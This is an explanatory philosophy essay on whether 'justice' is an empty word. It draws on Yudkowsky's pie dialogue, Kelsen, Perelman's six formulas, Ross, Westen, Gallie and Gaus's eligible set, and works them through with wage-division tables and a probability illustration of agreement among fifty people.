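# Can the word "justice" be empty? Human psychological similarity and agreement about moral terms

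## What would it mean for the word "justice" to be empty?

Justice is a central idea in ethics and in legal and political philosophy. People apply it to single actions, laws, public policies and whole social structures, and they treat injustice in any of these as a strong reason, sometimes a conclusive one, to reject it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, the most plausible candidate for a core definition comes from the *Institutes* of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law: the constant and perpetual will to give each person his due. This definition doesn't specify what is due to whom, and people disagree about that. They usually assume that they are arguing about the same thing. Whether they are right to assume this is a question for metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and whether anything in the world corresponds to them.

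Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Bedrock of Fairness* (2008) illustrates the problem with a dialogue. Three travellers, Xannon, Yancy and Zaire, find a blueberry pie in a forest clearing and agree at once to divide it fairly. Yancy thinks a fair division is a third each. Zaire, who is hungry, thinks it is half for him and a quarter for each of the others. The travellers say "fair" where a philosopher might say "just", but the words are close in meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Western Theories of Justice* points out that the Oxford English Dictionary gives one as a synonym for the other.

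Xannon proposes counting everyone's idea of fairness equally and taking the average. Xannon and Yancy favor equal thirds and Zaire wants half, so Zaire would get (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2) ÷ 3, or 14/36 of the pie, and the others would get 11/36 each. Zaire asks why an opinion should get double weight because two people hold it, when he rates his own theory a hundred times better than theirs. Weighted by that rating, the average would give him 49.7% of the pie, almost exactly the half he asked for. Yancy objects that an equal split already takes Zaire's wishes into account, so averaging counts them twice.

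By now they are arguing about what fairness is. Yancy thinks it is equal division, whatever anyone believes, so a society whose members all believed that men should get twice as much pie as women would still cut its pies unfairly. Xannon can't see where fairness could exist except in people's minds, and thinks its whole point is to let people agree on a division when they would otherwise fight. Yancy replies that for any principle, some possible mind will reject it, so the search for a level on which everyone agrees never ends. Zaire thinks there is nothing to discuss. He wants half, Yancy wants him to have a third, and he asks why Yancy doesn't just say "equal" if that is all "fair" means.

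### One dispute, or one word with three uses?

The political philosopher John Rawls offered an account of how people with rival principles of justice can still be talking about the same thing. In a passage reprinted in *A Theory of Justice Excerpts* (2015), he grants that people disagree about which principles should govern their association, but says they each see the need for some set of principles to assign basic rights and duties and settle the proper division of the benefits and burdens of cooperation. The *concept* of justice is the role these sets of principles share, and a *conception* of justice is a particular person's or theory's account of what the concept requires. On this reading, the travellers share a concept, roughly the proper way to divide a find among people with competing claims to it, but hold three conceptions of it.

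The other possibility is that they are using one word with three different meanings. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. His first example comes from William James. A man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them, and bystanders disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north of the animal, then east, south and west. He doesn't if it means passing in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once the bystanders separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about, whereas the parties to a substantive dispute would still disagree about something.

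Chalmers points out that two people may both intend "go round" to mean whatever their community means by it. They then mean the same thing, and one of them is wrong about what that is, but their quarrel is still pointless. So a shared dictionary meaning does not guarantee a real disagreement, and this applies to moral words too.

If everyone in the pie dispute says "equal shares" for Yancy's standard and "shares by hunger" for Zaire's, all three can agree that thirds are equal and that giving Zaire half does more for the hungriest man. They still don't agree how to cut the pie. The remaining dispute might be a disagreement in content, where one person accepts that Zaire ought to get a third, another accepts that he ought to get half, and the two claims cannot both be true. Or it might be a mere clash of wants, as Zaire believes, which needs no common subject at all. Yudkowsky leaves his characters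 roughly where they started on this question.

Some of the readers who replied to him provide evidence, perhaps unintentionally, that there is a common subject. One remarked that it would not be fair to give everyone an equal portion of insulin, since only diabetics need it. If "fair" meant "equal", this would be a contradiction, and it plainly isn't. Another asked about a case in which one traveller has swallowed poison and the pie is the antidote, and a third supposed that Zaire's wife had baked the pie and left it for him. Need and ownership seem to bear on the question even for someone who began on Yancy's side. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] The Bedrock of Fairness*, a later reposting of the dialogue, noticed that a good argument will convince some people that they had the definition of "fair" wrong, and that they then act on the new one. That would be odd if each person's word just named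 whatever procedure he started with. But these readers all come from one English-language website, so their replies can't show much about anyone else.

Professional philosophers use "justice" less uniformly than Rawls's distinction suggests. Johannsen (2019), in *Conceptual Disagreement about Justice*, argues that they use it for two different things. Rawls and many other liberals use it for what is right for institutions, all things considered. Isaiah Berlin and other pluralists use it for one basic value among several, which the others sometimes outweigh. Suppose someone cannot meet his basic needs because of his own imprudence. Johannsen thinks it may be fair not to compensate him and yet not right, all things considered. A pluralist could then call the refusal just and a Rawlsian could call it unjust, even if they agreed completely about what to do for the man.

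Johannsen treats the dispute as more than verbal. Both camps regard justice as the first virtue of institutions and as the part of morality that deals with fairness in distribution and rectification, so they can argue about which use of the word better fits that description. One critic, Louis-Philippe Hodgson, doubts that the dispute involves any theoretical disagreement, in which case it would be merely verbal.

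That people fight hard over the word "justice" is weak evidence that they mean the same thing by it. Chalmers observes that whether an act counts as "torture" or "murder" can be a verbal question and still have grave consequences, because so much follows from the label. "Unjust" is also a label of that sort, so two people who meant entirely different things by it would both have reason to want others to apply it their way. This is roughly what Zaire suspects about Yancy.

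### Four ways for a word to be empty

The charge that "justice" is empty could mean at least four things, and each calls for different evidence.

The word might have no content. The economist Friedrich Hayek said this about the phrase "social justice". He thought that justice made sense as a property of individual conduct, under rules that had evolved to let a market economy work, but that talking about social justice as an ideal standard of distribution was as meaningless as talking about a "moral stone". If Hayek was right, people who argue about whether a country's distribution of income is socially just aren't claiming anything, true or false.

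The word might also be empty in the sense that speakers share no meaning for it, even though each of them means something by it. Macklem, in *The Price We Pay For Justice*, describes a split that Aristotle had already noticed. "Justice" can cover everything good about a society, or it can name one special value, that of giving each person their due. Suppose a governor pardons a repentant thief. Someone using the broad sense may call the pardon just because it was a good thing to do. Someone using the narrow sense may call it unjust but still approve of it as mercy. Both speakers mean something definite, and their two senses still overlap a good deal. "Justice" would be empty between speakers if its uses varied so much that they had nothing in common.

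In a third case, speakers share the content, but nothing in the world satisfies it. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" to mean a substance that burning things give off. They understood each other well enough, but there is no such substance. According to *error theory*, moral talk is in the same position, because people who make moral claims try to state facts and never succeed. Non-cognitivism denies that they are trying to state facts. Zaire comes close to error theory when he attributes all talk of fairness to a delusion that everybody shares. Yancy asks him what exactly people are deluded about, and Zaire declines to answer. The question is reasonable, because a modern chemist can point to the false belief behind "phlogiston", and an error theorist should be able to give a similar account of justice.

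Finally, a word with shared content and real instances may have no application in some circumstances. David Hume imagined an abundance so complete that everyone already has whatever they could want. Nobody there would need rules about shares, and Hume thought nobody would ever have dreamed of justice. Likewise, if the people in the clearing had found fifty pies, they would not have needed to discuss how to divide them. Hume took the same view of close families because he believed their members identify too strongly with one another's interests to press claims, though philosophers still dispute that example. The word's lack of application in such cases gives no reason to doubt it elsewhere.

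A critic of "justice" can't consistently make all of these charges. Error theory requires moral claims to have content, because a claim without content can't be false. Hume's point about abundance also assumes that people know what justice is, at least well enough to see that it would be useless when goods are abundant.

### Thick terms and thin ones

How easily a moral word could turn out empty depends partly on how much it describes. To call Max courageous is to praise him and also to describe him as willing to face risk. Philosophers call such terms *thick*. They call "good" and "right" *thin* because these words evaluate without describing much. Kyle explains in *Justice, thick versus thin* that it is hard to deny that some acts have the property of being courageous, but much easier to deny that any have the property of being right. An error theory is therefore harder to defend for thick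 terms, though some philosophers doubt that the distinction matters this much.

"Justice" is hard to classify as thick or thin. Bernard Williams came to place it between the two, for reasons that Kyle finds unconvincing. Kyle sees a stronger case for calling it thick, based on R. M. Hare's test of whether the description or the evaluation is more firmly attached to the word. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the example of a court that knowingly punishes a man for something he clearly did not do. The procedure is unjust, and anyone who disputes that description is only pretending not to know the word. The praise in "just" is less firmly attached. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus disparages justice as weaker than injustice, and his listeners understand him without difficulty.

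A word with fixed cases of this kind is hard to empty of content. But Hare and Williams both held that a thick term's meaning depends on a particular culture's beliefs and values, and that another culture may have no equivalent. If they were right, the thickness of "justice" makes it less likely that the word has no content, but more likely that it has no content everyone shares.

### The argument from similar minds

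One reply to the worry appeals to human nature. It goes in three steps:

1. Justice requires possible agreement. It concerns how people treat one another, so a rule that some of them would reject even when reasoning at their best is not a rule of justice.
2. Human minds are similar. According to the thesis of the *psychological unity of humankind*, which its defenders support with an argument from evolution, all human beings share the same complex mental machinery, apart from defects and minor variation.
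3. So agreement is likely. People who were fully informed and made no mistakes in reasoning would probably find some rules that they could all accept, and "justice" is probably not empty.

The argument's conclusion is only probable, so someone who accepts every step can still admit that "justice" might have been empty. As the first step defines it, the word would be empty if people shared the idea of a rule acceptable to all of them but no rule satisfied it. "Agreement" is also ambiguous. People can agree about what the word "justice" means and disagree about which rules are just, as Rawls's distinction between concept and conception allows. A defender of the argument might hope that similar minds secure either kind of agreement, or both.

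The second step applies only to humans, so the argument gives no reason to expect that they could agree on anything with an alien whose mental machinery is different. If the first step holds for all minds and no such agreement is possible, there would be no justice between humans and the alien.

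## Is "justice" only a formula that anyone can fill as they like?

The suspicion that "justice" has no content of its own is much older than modern metaethics. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates says that everyone understands the same thing by "iron" or "silver", but that people disagree with one another, and even with themselves, about "justice" and "goodness". He is discussing rhetoric, and thinks that a speaker can most easily mislead an audience about the doubtful words, and that anyone who wants to master persuasion must first learn which words those are.

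The passage supports less than it seems to. Two people can understand the same thing by "silver" and still disagree about whether a coin is made of it, and Socrates doesn't say whether disputes about justice are of that kind. His remark that people disagree with themselves even counts a little against emptiness. Someone who called a sentence just yesterday and calls it unjust today usually thinks he was wrong yesterday, and if the word had no content there would have been nothing to be wrong about. (A mere change of feeling might look much the same from outside, though.)

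In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume explains why people overlook the disagreement. Writers of all nations and ages praise justice, and most people credit reason for this. Hume agrees that reason explains whatever agreement is real, but he thinks some of the apparent agreement comes from language. "Virtue" and its equivalents in other languages imply praise, so using such a word to blame someone would be misusing it. To find out whether people agree, we have to look at what they praise. Homer and the French writer Fénelon, who wrote a sequel of sorts to the *Odyssey*, both commend heroism and prudence. But Homer's Achilles is more ferocious than Fénelon would let a hero be, and his Ulysses lies even when he gains nothing by it, while Fénelon has Ulysses's son risk his life rather than depart from the truth.

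Hume concludes that there is very little merit in announcing general moral precepts, because the people who first used "charity" as a term of praise had already taught everyone to be charitable. He mentions in passing that such words have some "other meaning" besides praise, but doesn't say how much. "Justice" must have some meaning beyond praise, or Thrasymachus could not have disparaged justice and been understood.

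### "To each his own"

In the twentieth century several legal theorists argued that this other meaning has little or no content. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), called Justinian's definition, shortened to "to each his own", an empty formula because it leaves open what each person's own is. He objected to Kant's categorical imperative, which he paraphrased as the doctrine that people should act only on principles they will to be binding on everyone, because it leaves open which principles they should will. Kelsen thought that almost all the famous definitions of justice presuppose the answer they are supposed to supply.

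In 1701 the ruler who was about to become the first king in Prussia founded an order of knighthood, open only to nobles, with the motto *suum cuique*, Latin for "to each his own". The Nazis put the German version, *Jedem das Seine*, on the gate of the Buchenwald concentration camp. An essay in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (2015) concludes that the formula can justify any order. It also explains that the formula often sounds informative because, where most people already agree about what a slave, a nobleman or a citizen should get, nobody needs to spell it out. The Roman jurist Ulpian, however, listed the phrase together with two other precepts, to live honorably and to harm no one, and Buchenwald violated the precept to harm no one however "to each his own" is interpreted.

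In a separate argument, Kelsen says that a just social order would satisfy everyone, which no order can do because people's wishes conflict. A legislator can try instead to satisfy the needs he considers worthy, but then he has to rank them. A Christian who puts the soul first will rank them differently from a materialist, and a liberal differently from a socialist. Kelsen thinks that these ultimate rankings come from emotion and that no reasoning can settle them. He allows that liberals and socialists often share an end and disagree only about the means, which is a factual question that experience could in principle answer.

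Kelsen objects that no order fits the description "an order that satisfies everyone". The description still has a meaning, so his objection would make "justice" like "phlogiston", a meaningful word for something that doesn't exist. He also denies that agreement can rescue justice. He admits that many people share values, but points out that most people once believed that the sun went round the earth. This is a good objection to treating agreement as proof of an independent moral fact. It is weaker against the argument from similar minds, which holds that a rule is just partly because everyone can accept it.

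### Six ways to divide a wage bill

The Belgian philosopher Chaim Perelman looked for what the rival uses of "justice" have in common. In an essay first published in French in 1945, he listed six formulas that people have proposed: to each the same thing; to each according to merits, works, needs or rank; and to each according to what the law assigns him. He found that they all share one rule, which he called *formal justice*. It requires people to treat members of the same "essential category" alike. The formulas differ over which categories are essential.

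Suppose a workshop has 1,200 euros to pay three workers for a week. Ruth packed 30 crates, Omar 20 and Lena 10. Lena is new and slow but worked hardest, putting in 50 hours to Ruth's 40 and Omar's 30. Omar supports a household of four, and the other two live alone. Lena belongs to the owner's family, whose members by custom count double. The three also signed contracts, for 500, 350 and 350 euros. If the owner divides the money in proportion to whatever each formula picks out, the results are these:

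| To each ... | Measured by | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same thing | equal shares | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| according to merits | hours of effort | 400 | 300 | 500 |
| according to works | crates packed | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| according to needs | size of household | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| according to rank | family counts double | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| according to legal entitlement | contract | 500 | 350 | 350 |

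Every row satisfies formal justice, since the owner would pay any other worker with the same hours, crates or household by the same measure. Yet Omar's pay ranges from 300 to 800 euros. The owner also has choices within the rows, such as measuring works by the value of what is in the crates, or merit by care instead of hours. Perelman knew that people are often drawn to several formulas at once. They then fall back on equity, a sense of reasonable compromise that he called the crutch of justice and for which he had no formula.

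### What exactly is empty?

The Danish jurist Alf Ross made the broadest charge in *On Law and Justice* (1959). If Omar says that it is unjust to pay by the crate, then according to Ross he has given no reason against the rule. Ross compared invoking justice to banging on the table, which makes a demand more forceful but adds nothing that anyone could discuss. He thought that people who say they oppose a rule because it is unjust should say instead that it is unjust because they oppose it. He found appeals to equality no better, because everyone accepts that like cases deserve like treatment, and the disagreement is over which cases are alike. Someone who demands equal pay for men and women in the name of equality has already assumed that sex is irrelevant to pay, which is what an opponent denies.

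Millard (2013), in *Alf Ross and Realist Conceptions of Legislation*, describes Ross's metaethics as non-cognitivist, which explains why the charge is so broad. If nobody who calls a rule unjust is trying to state a fact, a better formula won't answer it. But Ross allowed that a judge, or anyone else who has to apply an existing rule, acts justly by applying it correctly and unjustly by deciding arbitrarily. So if the workshop pays by the crate and the clerk underpays Omar out of dislike, Ross can call that unjust, though he won't call the rule itself unjust.

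In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the American legal scholar Peter Westen criticized a related idea, equality. He argued that any two people are alike in some respects and different in others, so "treat like people alike" must mean people who are alike in the respects that matter. To know which respects matter, we need a rule about who should get what, and once we have that rule, we can simply apply it. If Ruth's contract entitles her to 500 euros, she should get 500 euros, and comparing her with Omar adds nothing. Westen didn't think that rights were empty. He wanted lawyers to argue about them directly and stop talking about equality.

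Hayek's target was narrower still, since he accepted that individual conduct, such as breaking a contract, can be unjust. In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), he rejected "social justice" because, he argued, nobody decides the overall pattern of incomes in a market economy. If nurses earn less than bankers, the difference results from countless separate transactions.

He conceded that "social justice" would have a meaning in a command economy, where some authority sets everyone's income. This concedes a lot, because a phrase that makes sense under one economic system is not meaningless. At most, it has no application under another, much as Hume thought that justice had no application amid unlimited abundance. The phrase may apply in a market too, since legislators can roughly foresee what pattern of incomes a set of tax and property laws will produce, and they can change the laws, so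 there is some conduct to assess.

### Consistency and its limits

One reply is that even a merely formal rule excludes arbitrary exceptions. Heller (1987), in *Beyond Justice*, imagines a rule that every student with at least 340 marks in the school-leaving examination may enter law school. If a university turns away a student who has the marks, we can see that this is unjust without knowing whether 340 is a sensible threshold. People who object to the threshold have to propose another rule, which they must also apply consistently.

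Westen's answer is that the rule gives the student a place, and that the university would have wronged her just as much if she had been the only applicant. Heller's own account makes this answer easier to give. She thinks that the rule creates the relevant categories, and that Perelman's wording suggests instead that they exist before it.

Kent Greenawalt, replying to Westen in *How Empty Is the Idea of Equality?* (1983), argued that the principle of equality has some force of its own. This is easiest to see where nobody has a right to any particular amount. An employer who owes no bonuses might give bonuses to two of his three clerks and have no reason for leaving out the third. Her complaint is that the others got a bonus, since she had no right to one herself. Westen could say she has a right not to be left out for no reason when others receive something, but that right is itself about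 how people fare compared with one another, so it restates the principle of equality.

Erwin Chemerinsky's *In Defense of Equality* (1983) makes the bolder claim that equality creates a presumption of equal treatment, so whoever wants to discriminate bears the burden of justifying it. Chemerinsky accused Westen of showing that equality is not enough to decide a case and then concluding that it is unnecessary. The presumption does have content, but it looks like part of a modern egalitarian conception of justice, not part of the concept that egalitarians and aristocrats share. The Prussian king who reserved his order for nobles didn't think he had to justify leaving out commoners, and he took himself to be giving each his due.

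Consistency is more plausibly part of the shared concept, but by itself it gives little guidance about what is just. Suppose an official enforces a law expelling a persecuted minority from a town but lets one family stay because he likes them. He has treated like cases differently. Heller holds that such exceptions are moral offenses even when the rule has nothing to do with morality, yet few people would blame the official for sparing the family, and fewer still would advise him to be consistent and expel them. Either inconsistency is only a weak reason for criticism, or it matters only when the rule itself is tolerable. We can't determine which rules are tolerable from the formal idea alone.

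### Fillings that nobody accepts

If people could fill in the formula as they liked, any rule would count as a conception of justice, provided its supporters applied it consistently. Suppose the owner of the workshop pays Ruth, Omar and Lena according to the day of the week each was born, and calls this just. His workers would find this baffling, unlike an appeal to need or output. They would understand him if he added that the gods favor people born on Sundays, but only because this turns a birthday into a sort of rank or merit. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued similarly in *Moral Beliefs* (1958) that thinking it good to clasp one's hands three times an hour would make no sense as a moral view without some special background.

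So Perelman's six formulas come from a limited set of considerations that people recognize as relevant to justice, even when they think a particular one is outweighed or, like rank, discredited. The readers who mentioned insulin or the wife who baked the pie were drawing on the same set.

Some verdicts also seem fixed, such as the verdict that a court acts unjustly when it knowingly punishes an innocent man, which is Anscombe's example. The formula "to each the punishment that most benefits the public" would sometimes make that punishment just. But someone might sincerely believe that a court should convict an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot, and would naturally describe the conviction as right even though it was unjust. Ross could reply that the case reveals only a feeling that nearly everyone shares. But a cynic who didn't mind the conviction would still know that "unjust" was the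 word for it, and he couldn't know this from his feelings.

Cases like this may be easier to agree on than any positive ideal. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* essay says this experience underlies a principle that the German jurist Gustav Radbruch proposed in 1946. Radbruch held that a judge should normally apply even an unjust statute, but should treat it as void if its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. German lawyers used the principle in dealing with Nazi crimes, and it was central again in the trials of East German border guards for shootings at the Berlin Wall. It presupposes that a judge can recognize extreme injustice without a complete theory of justice, though courts' use of the principle doesn't prove that they always identified such injustice correctly.

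### One concept with a permanent dispute

A few fixed cases and a list of relevant considerations still leave a great deal to argue about, and someone might wonder whether a word with such an unsettled use expresses one concept. Rondel (2016), in *How Pure Should Justice Be?*, argues that no definition will settle what is just. Whatever conditions a theory lays down, a person can grant that a policy meets them and then ask, without contradiction, whether the policy is just. John Stuart Mill could see that "this is the most useful policy, but is it just?" is a sensible question. The old formula is almost an exception, since it would be odd to ask whether giving people exactly their due is just, but only because it doesn't specify what is due. Any definition specific enough to tell us how to divide a wage bill can be questioned in this way. This doesn't make the word empty. G. E. Moore, who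 invented this kind of test for the word "good", compared "good" to "yellow", which he also thought nobody could define and which plainly has a meaning.

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie tried to explain how people could argue endlessly about a concept and still share it. He imagined a sport in which teams become champions by the quality of their play, not by points. One group of supporters prizes speed, another prizes control, and each insists that its own team are the true champions. No umpire can settle this, but the supporters are still arguing about the same thing. Gallie thought that some real concepts work this way, including art, democracy and social justice. People use such a concept to judge something complex favorably, but they can rank its parts differently, and their use of the concept can change with circumstances. Each side knows that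 others contest its use. All sides also accept the authority of an exemplar from which their use derives, just as the teams all learned from one admired way of playing. Gallie thought that their rivalry might sustain or even improve on what they admired.

"Justice" fits most of this well. The six formulas are the parts, and the dispute over Omar's pay is about how to rank them. The exemplar is harder to find. Christians can point to the life of Jesus, but no founding act of justice has comparable authority for everyone who uses the word. The fixed cases may serve instead. If Ruth, Omar and Lena all count punishing the innocent and the clerk's cheating as unjust, each can argue that their own formula best extends the judgments they all already accept. They then have a common subject, and Ross's comparison with banging on the table looks wrong, since one bang can't be inconsistent with another.

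Having a common subject doesn't give Omar and Ruth an answer. They could agree on every fixed case and apply their own rules consistently, and Omar could still claim 800 euros while Ruth offered him 400. How far the subject is shared beyond speakers like them depends partly on other languages and societies, and Gallie's account suggests that it is shared only among people who accept the same cases as a starting point.

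## If justice is what people could agree on, could there be no such thing?

Omar and Ruth might give up on formulas and look for a rule about pay that both could accept. They might decide that being acceptable to both is part of what makes a rule just. This creates a new risk, because there may be no such rule. That possibility came up in an online argument about what moral words refer to.

### What Bob doesn't know about his own morality

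In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a simple machine that plans how to save a child tied to a railway track. The machine labels the outcome in which the child lives, then gives the same label to each action that leads to it: flipping a switch, pulling the string that flips it, pressing the button that pulls the string. For this machine, "should" means "leads to the child living". Yudkowsky thinks that a human being's "should" stands for a similar but far larger computation, whose result depends on whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much more. It also includes the moral arguments that would sway the person if he heard them, and since nobody has heard them all, nobody knows everything that his own morality implies.

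The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that Yudkowsky's account makes moral disagreement impossible. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. They plainly disagree. But if Bob's claim is true whenever Bob's own morality prohibits abortion, Sally can agree that it does and still say that abortion isn't wrong, because she is talking about her own morality. They would be talking past each other. Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky wasn't analysing morality.

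Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) replies that Bob's opinion doesn't determine what Bob's morality prohibits. A short description can have consequences that nobody could see just by reading it. For example, a Turing machine, a very simple kind of computer, with only six states and two symbols can write more than 10<sup>1439</sup> ones before it stops. Bob may be wrong about what a fetus can sense, or confusion about consciousness may have distorted his idea of a person. A religious upbringing that he no longer considers a good guide may still be influencing his judgement. Sally could correct him about any of these.

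This explains how Bob can be wrong, but he and Sally can disagree only if they are also talking about the same thing, as Yudkowsky accepts. In his example, Bob and Sally each believe that most people would adopt their view if they knew the same facts and heard the same arguments, so they treat their two moralities as roughly the same. They admit that they could be mistaken about this, in which case they would think they disagreed when they were actually following different procedures, like one machine built to make paperclips and another built to make pencils.

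Chappell answered in the comments that he had never denied that people can misjudge their own moral commitments, and had only stipulated that Bob had not misjudged his. He thought that Bob and Sally could disagree even if no argument would move either of them, and that denying this counted heavily against a theory. In his view, moral claims appeal to standards common to all fully reasonable agents. Some people are incurably unreasonable, so Bob could be wrong even if nothing short of brain surgery would change his mind. Yudkowsky holds that Bob and Sally have a common subject only if their minds are alike enough, but Chappell's view does not require this.

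### A standard that refers to other people

When the website reposted the discussion in 2012, a commenter suggested that Chappell's problem was less serious for justice than for personal ideals. If Bob cares most about his family and Sally about athletics, Sally can agree that Bob should skip his exercise tonight to go to his sister's concert, and Bob can agree that Sally should train instead of helping to plan her brother's wedding. Their ideals differ, but they don't disagree about what either of them should do.

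The commenter argues that because justice concerns how Bob and Sally treat each other, each one's idea of justice refers to the other's. Suppose both reason as well as they can and honestly want to find out what is just. If Bob still can't convince Sally that some rule is fair, justice doesn't require that rule. The same goes for anything Sally regards as a virtue of just people but can't justify to Bob. If they want to go on discussing how to treat each other, they have to keep looking for something they can agree on.

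Bob and Sally might never find anything they could agree on. The word "justice" would then be empty, as "phlogiston" is, and neither could truthfully accuse the other of breaking a rule of justice, whatever the other did. The commenter granted that this was possible in principle but thought it improbable, given the psychological unity of humankind. Psychopaths were no counterexample, in the commenter's view, because they just aren't interested in justice. The commenter added that there might be no justice between humans and aliens.

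Bob and Sally can't both define justice only as whatever the other thinks it is. If two diners each order whatever the other is having, neither has chosen a dish. Bob and Sally must each have something of their own, such as needs, interests or convictions about fairness, by which to judge a proposed rule.

We also need to know how good a rule has to be before Bob counts as accepting it. If he and Sally may each hold out for the rule they like best, they will agree only when they have the same favorite. People often accept rules they think are second-best, and an account of justice as agreement has to allow for this.

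### The eligible set

In *The Range of Justice*, the political philosopher Gerald Gaus starts from the decades-long disagreement among libertarians, egalitarians and utilitarians. He expects the free use of reason to keep producing such disagreement. He therefore looks for rules that everyone has sufficient reason to live by, rather than principles that everyone considers best. People may still rank these rules very differently.

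The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes the family of theories this one belongs to, which hold that a coercive law is justified only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. In Gaus's version, people's reasons can differ. If one person has apples and wants bananas, and another has bananas and wants apples, each has a reason to trade without needing to share or even know the other's reason. The example suggests that agreement doesn't always depend on similarity, since the two would have no reason to trade if both wanted only bananas.

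Philosophers disagree about what the requirement applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists three possibilities: all moral rules, political rules, or only some political rules. Gaus applies it to laws and to everyday moral rules, such as the rule that people should keep their promises.

Iverson (2013), in *Gaussean Equality*, explains that the "members of the public" whose consent Gaus asks for are improved versions of real people, who reason soundly and want rules that others can accept too. They keep the values of the people they represent and use only reasons that those people could reach with a realistic amount of thought.

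Each member ranks the proposed rules on some matter, along with the option of having no rule. Without a rule, people have what Gaus calls a *blameless liberty*. They may do as they like within the limits of one another's basic rights, and nobody has standing to complain. Some people see smoking this way. Preferring a rule is a serious step, because people who accept a rule of justice must be ready to resent others who break it, feel guilty if they break it themselves, and treat their own compliance as other people's business.

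The *eligible set* consists of the rules that every member ranks above having no rule. If everyone ranks one eligible rule below another, Gaus discards the lower one. This may leave several rules, one, or none.

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena are considering three of the earlier rules for dividing the 1,200 euros: equal shares, pay by the crate, and pay by size of household. Without a rule, the owner bargains with each of them separately. Their rankings, from best to worst, express what they think acceptable on reflection, not simply what they would earn.

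| Situation | Ruth | Omar | Lena | Eligible set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bargaining | crates, equal, **no rule**, household | household, equal, crates, **no rule** | equal, **no rule**, household, crates | equal |
| Ruth minds bargaining less | crates, **no rule**, equal, household | household, equal, crates, **no rule** | equal, **no rule**, household, crates | none |
| No rule means no work | crates, equal, household, **no rule** | household, equal, crates, **no rule** | equal, household, crates, **no rule** | all three |

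In the first situation, Lena rejects pay by the crate, and both she and Ruth reject pay by household. Only Lena ranks equal shares first, but all three prefer it to having no rule, so they could all agree on it.

Then Ruth comes to think that only she and the owner should decide what she earns. She still ranks the three rules in the same order, but "no rule" has moved up one place, above equal shares, and that change is enough to leave the set empty.

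In the third situation, the workshop will close unless the workers agree on a rule. Everyone now ranks "no rule" last, so all three rules are eligible, including pay by household, which two of the workers refused before. Gaus's second step doesn't remove any of them, because no rule is worse than another in everyone's ranking. The eligible set doesn't determine whether Omar earns 400 euros or 800.

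A worse baseline therefore makes emptiness less likely but leaves more rules to choose among. Gaus thinks a society can choose by voting or by gradually settling on a convention. Matthew Lister (2011), reviewing Gaus's *The Order of Public Reason*, describes how Gaus models the second process. People gain by following a rule that others already follow, so a rule with an accidental early lead can spread to everyone, including people who would have preferred a different one. Two societies with the same eligible set could end up with different rules, each binding on its own members. Lister suspects a bias against democracy in Gaus's argument. Gaus won't rely on voting as the general solution, partly because no voting procedure is uniquely justified, but neither is a process that depends on chance.

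A bad enough baseline could also make terrible rules eligible. If the alternative were hunger, the three workers might all prefer a rule that let the owner keep 1,000 of the 1,200 euros. Gaus guards against such results by barring members from proposing rules that threaten anyone's good, which includes bodily safety and control over the basic resources people need to live. This restriction is sensible, but it means that some of the content of justice comes from the restriction rather than the agreement.

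For the commenter's worry to come true, the set would have to be empty on every matter, not just pay. Gaus tests rules one at a time, and the same three workers might all prefer a rule against theft to having none. Even if the set were always empty, Gaus's theory would imply only that no moral rule has authority over everyone. Gaus isn't offering a general theory of justice, as Matthew Lister notes, and he allows philosophers to keep searching for moral truth by other means. The word "justice" would then have nothing to apply to only if a rule must be acceptable to everyone to be just, as the commenter proposed.

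### Fifty people and twenty rules

The chance that no rule is acceptable to everyone depends heavily on whether people object to the same rules. Suppose, as an illustration rather than an estimate, that 50 people consider 20 rules, and that each person prefers any given rule to having no rule with probability 0.9. If these judgments are independent, the probability that all 50 people accept a particular rule is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.005. The chance that at least one of the 20 rules is acceptable to everyone is then only about one in ten, even though each person accepts 18 of them on average.

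If people's judgements coincide completely, everyone accepts the same rules, and the expected number is 18. For cases in between, we can suppose that each rule has a common verdict, and that each person follows it with some fixed probability and otherwise judges independently. Each person still accepts 90% of the rules on average.

| How often a person follows the common verdict | Expected number of rules acceptable to all 50 |
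|---|---|
| never | 0.1 |
| half the time | 1.4 |
| nine times in ten | 10.9 |
| always | 18 |

People can differ somewhat without making "justice" empty, but they must be considerably alike, and the size of the group also matters. Three people judging independently would share between 14 and 15 rules on average, while 29 would share fewer than one.

This supports the commenter's appeal to human similarity only if people with similar minds agree about rules, and they don't always. Two people may favor opposite rules about who gets the last seat on a bus because they both want it.

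### The empty set objection

Critics of public justification argue that if every citizen's reasons count, the eligible set of laws would be empty or nearly so. There might be too few laws to maintain even the basic structure of a society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the empty set objection.

Iverson shows how a single principle can defeat a popular rule. Many people believe we have a duty to help others when doing so requires almost no sacrifice. But someone who cares deeply about what people deserve may object to helping those who have wasted what they had, or who can work but refuse to. Gaus accepts that one such objection is enough to defeat a right to assistance for the undeserving. He expects much more agreement on rules against harming people, which he thinks are part of every moral system and among the first rules children recognize as necessary to social life.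 Iverson worries that the surviving rules might still be too few for a workable social morality.

Even if everybody has an interest in having shared rules, the set can be empty, because there may be no single rule that everybody prefers to having none. In the second row of the workshop table, Ruth would accept pay by the crate, Lena would accept equal shares, and Omar would accept anything, so each of them prefers some rule to having none. But there is no rule that all three would accept.

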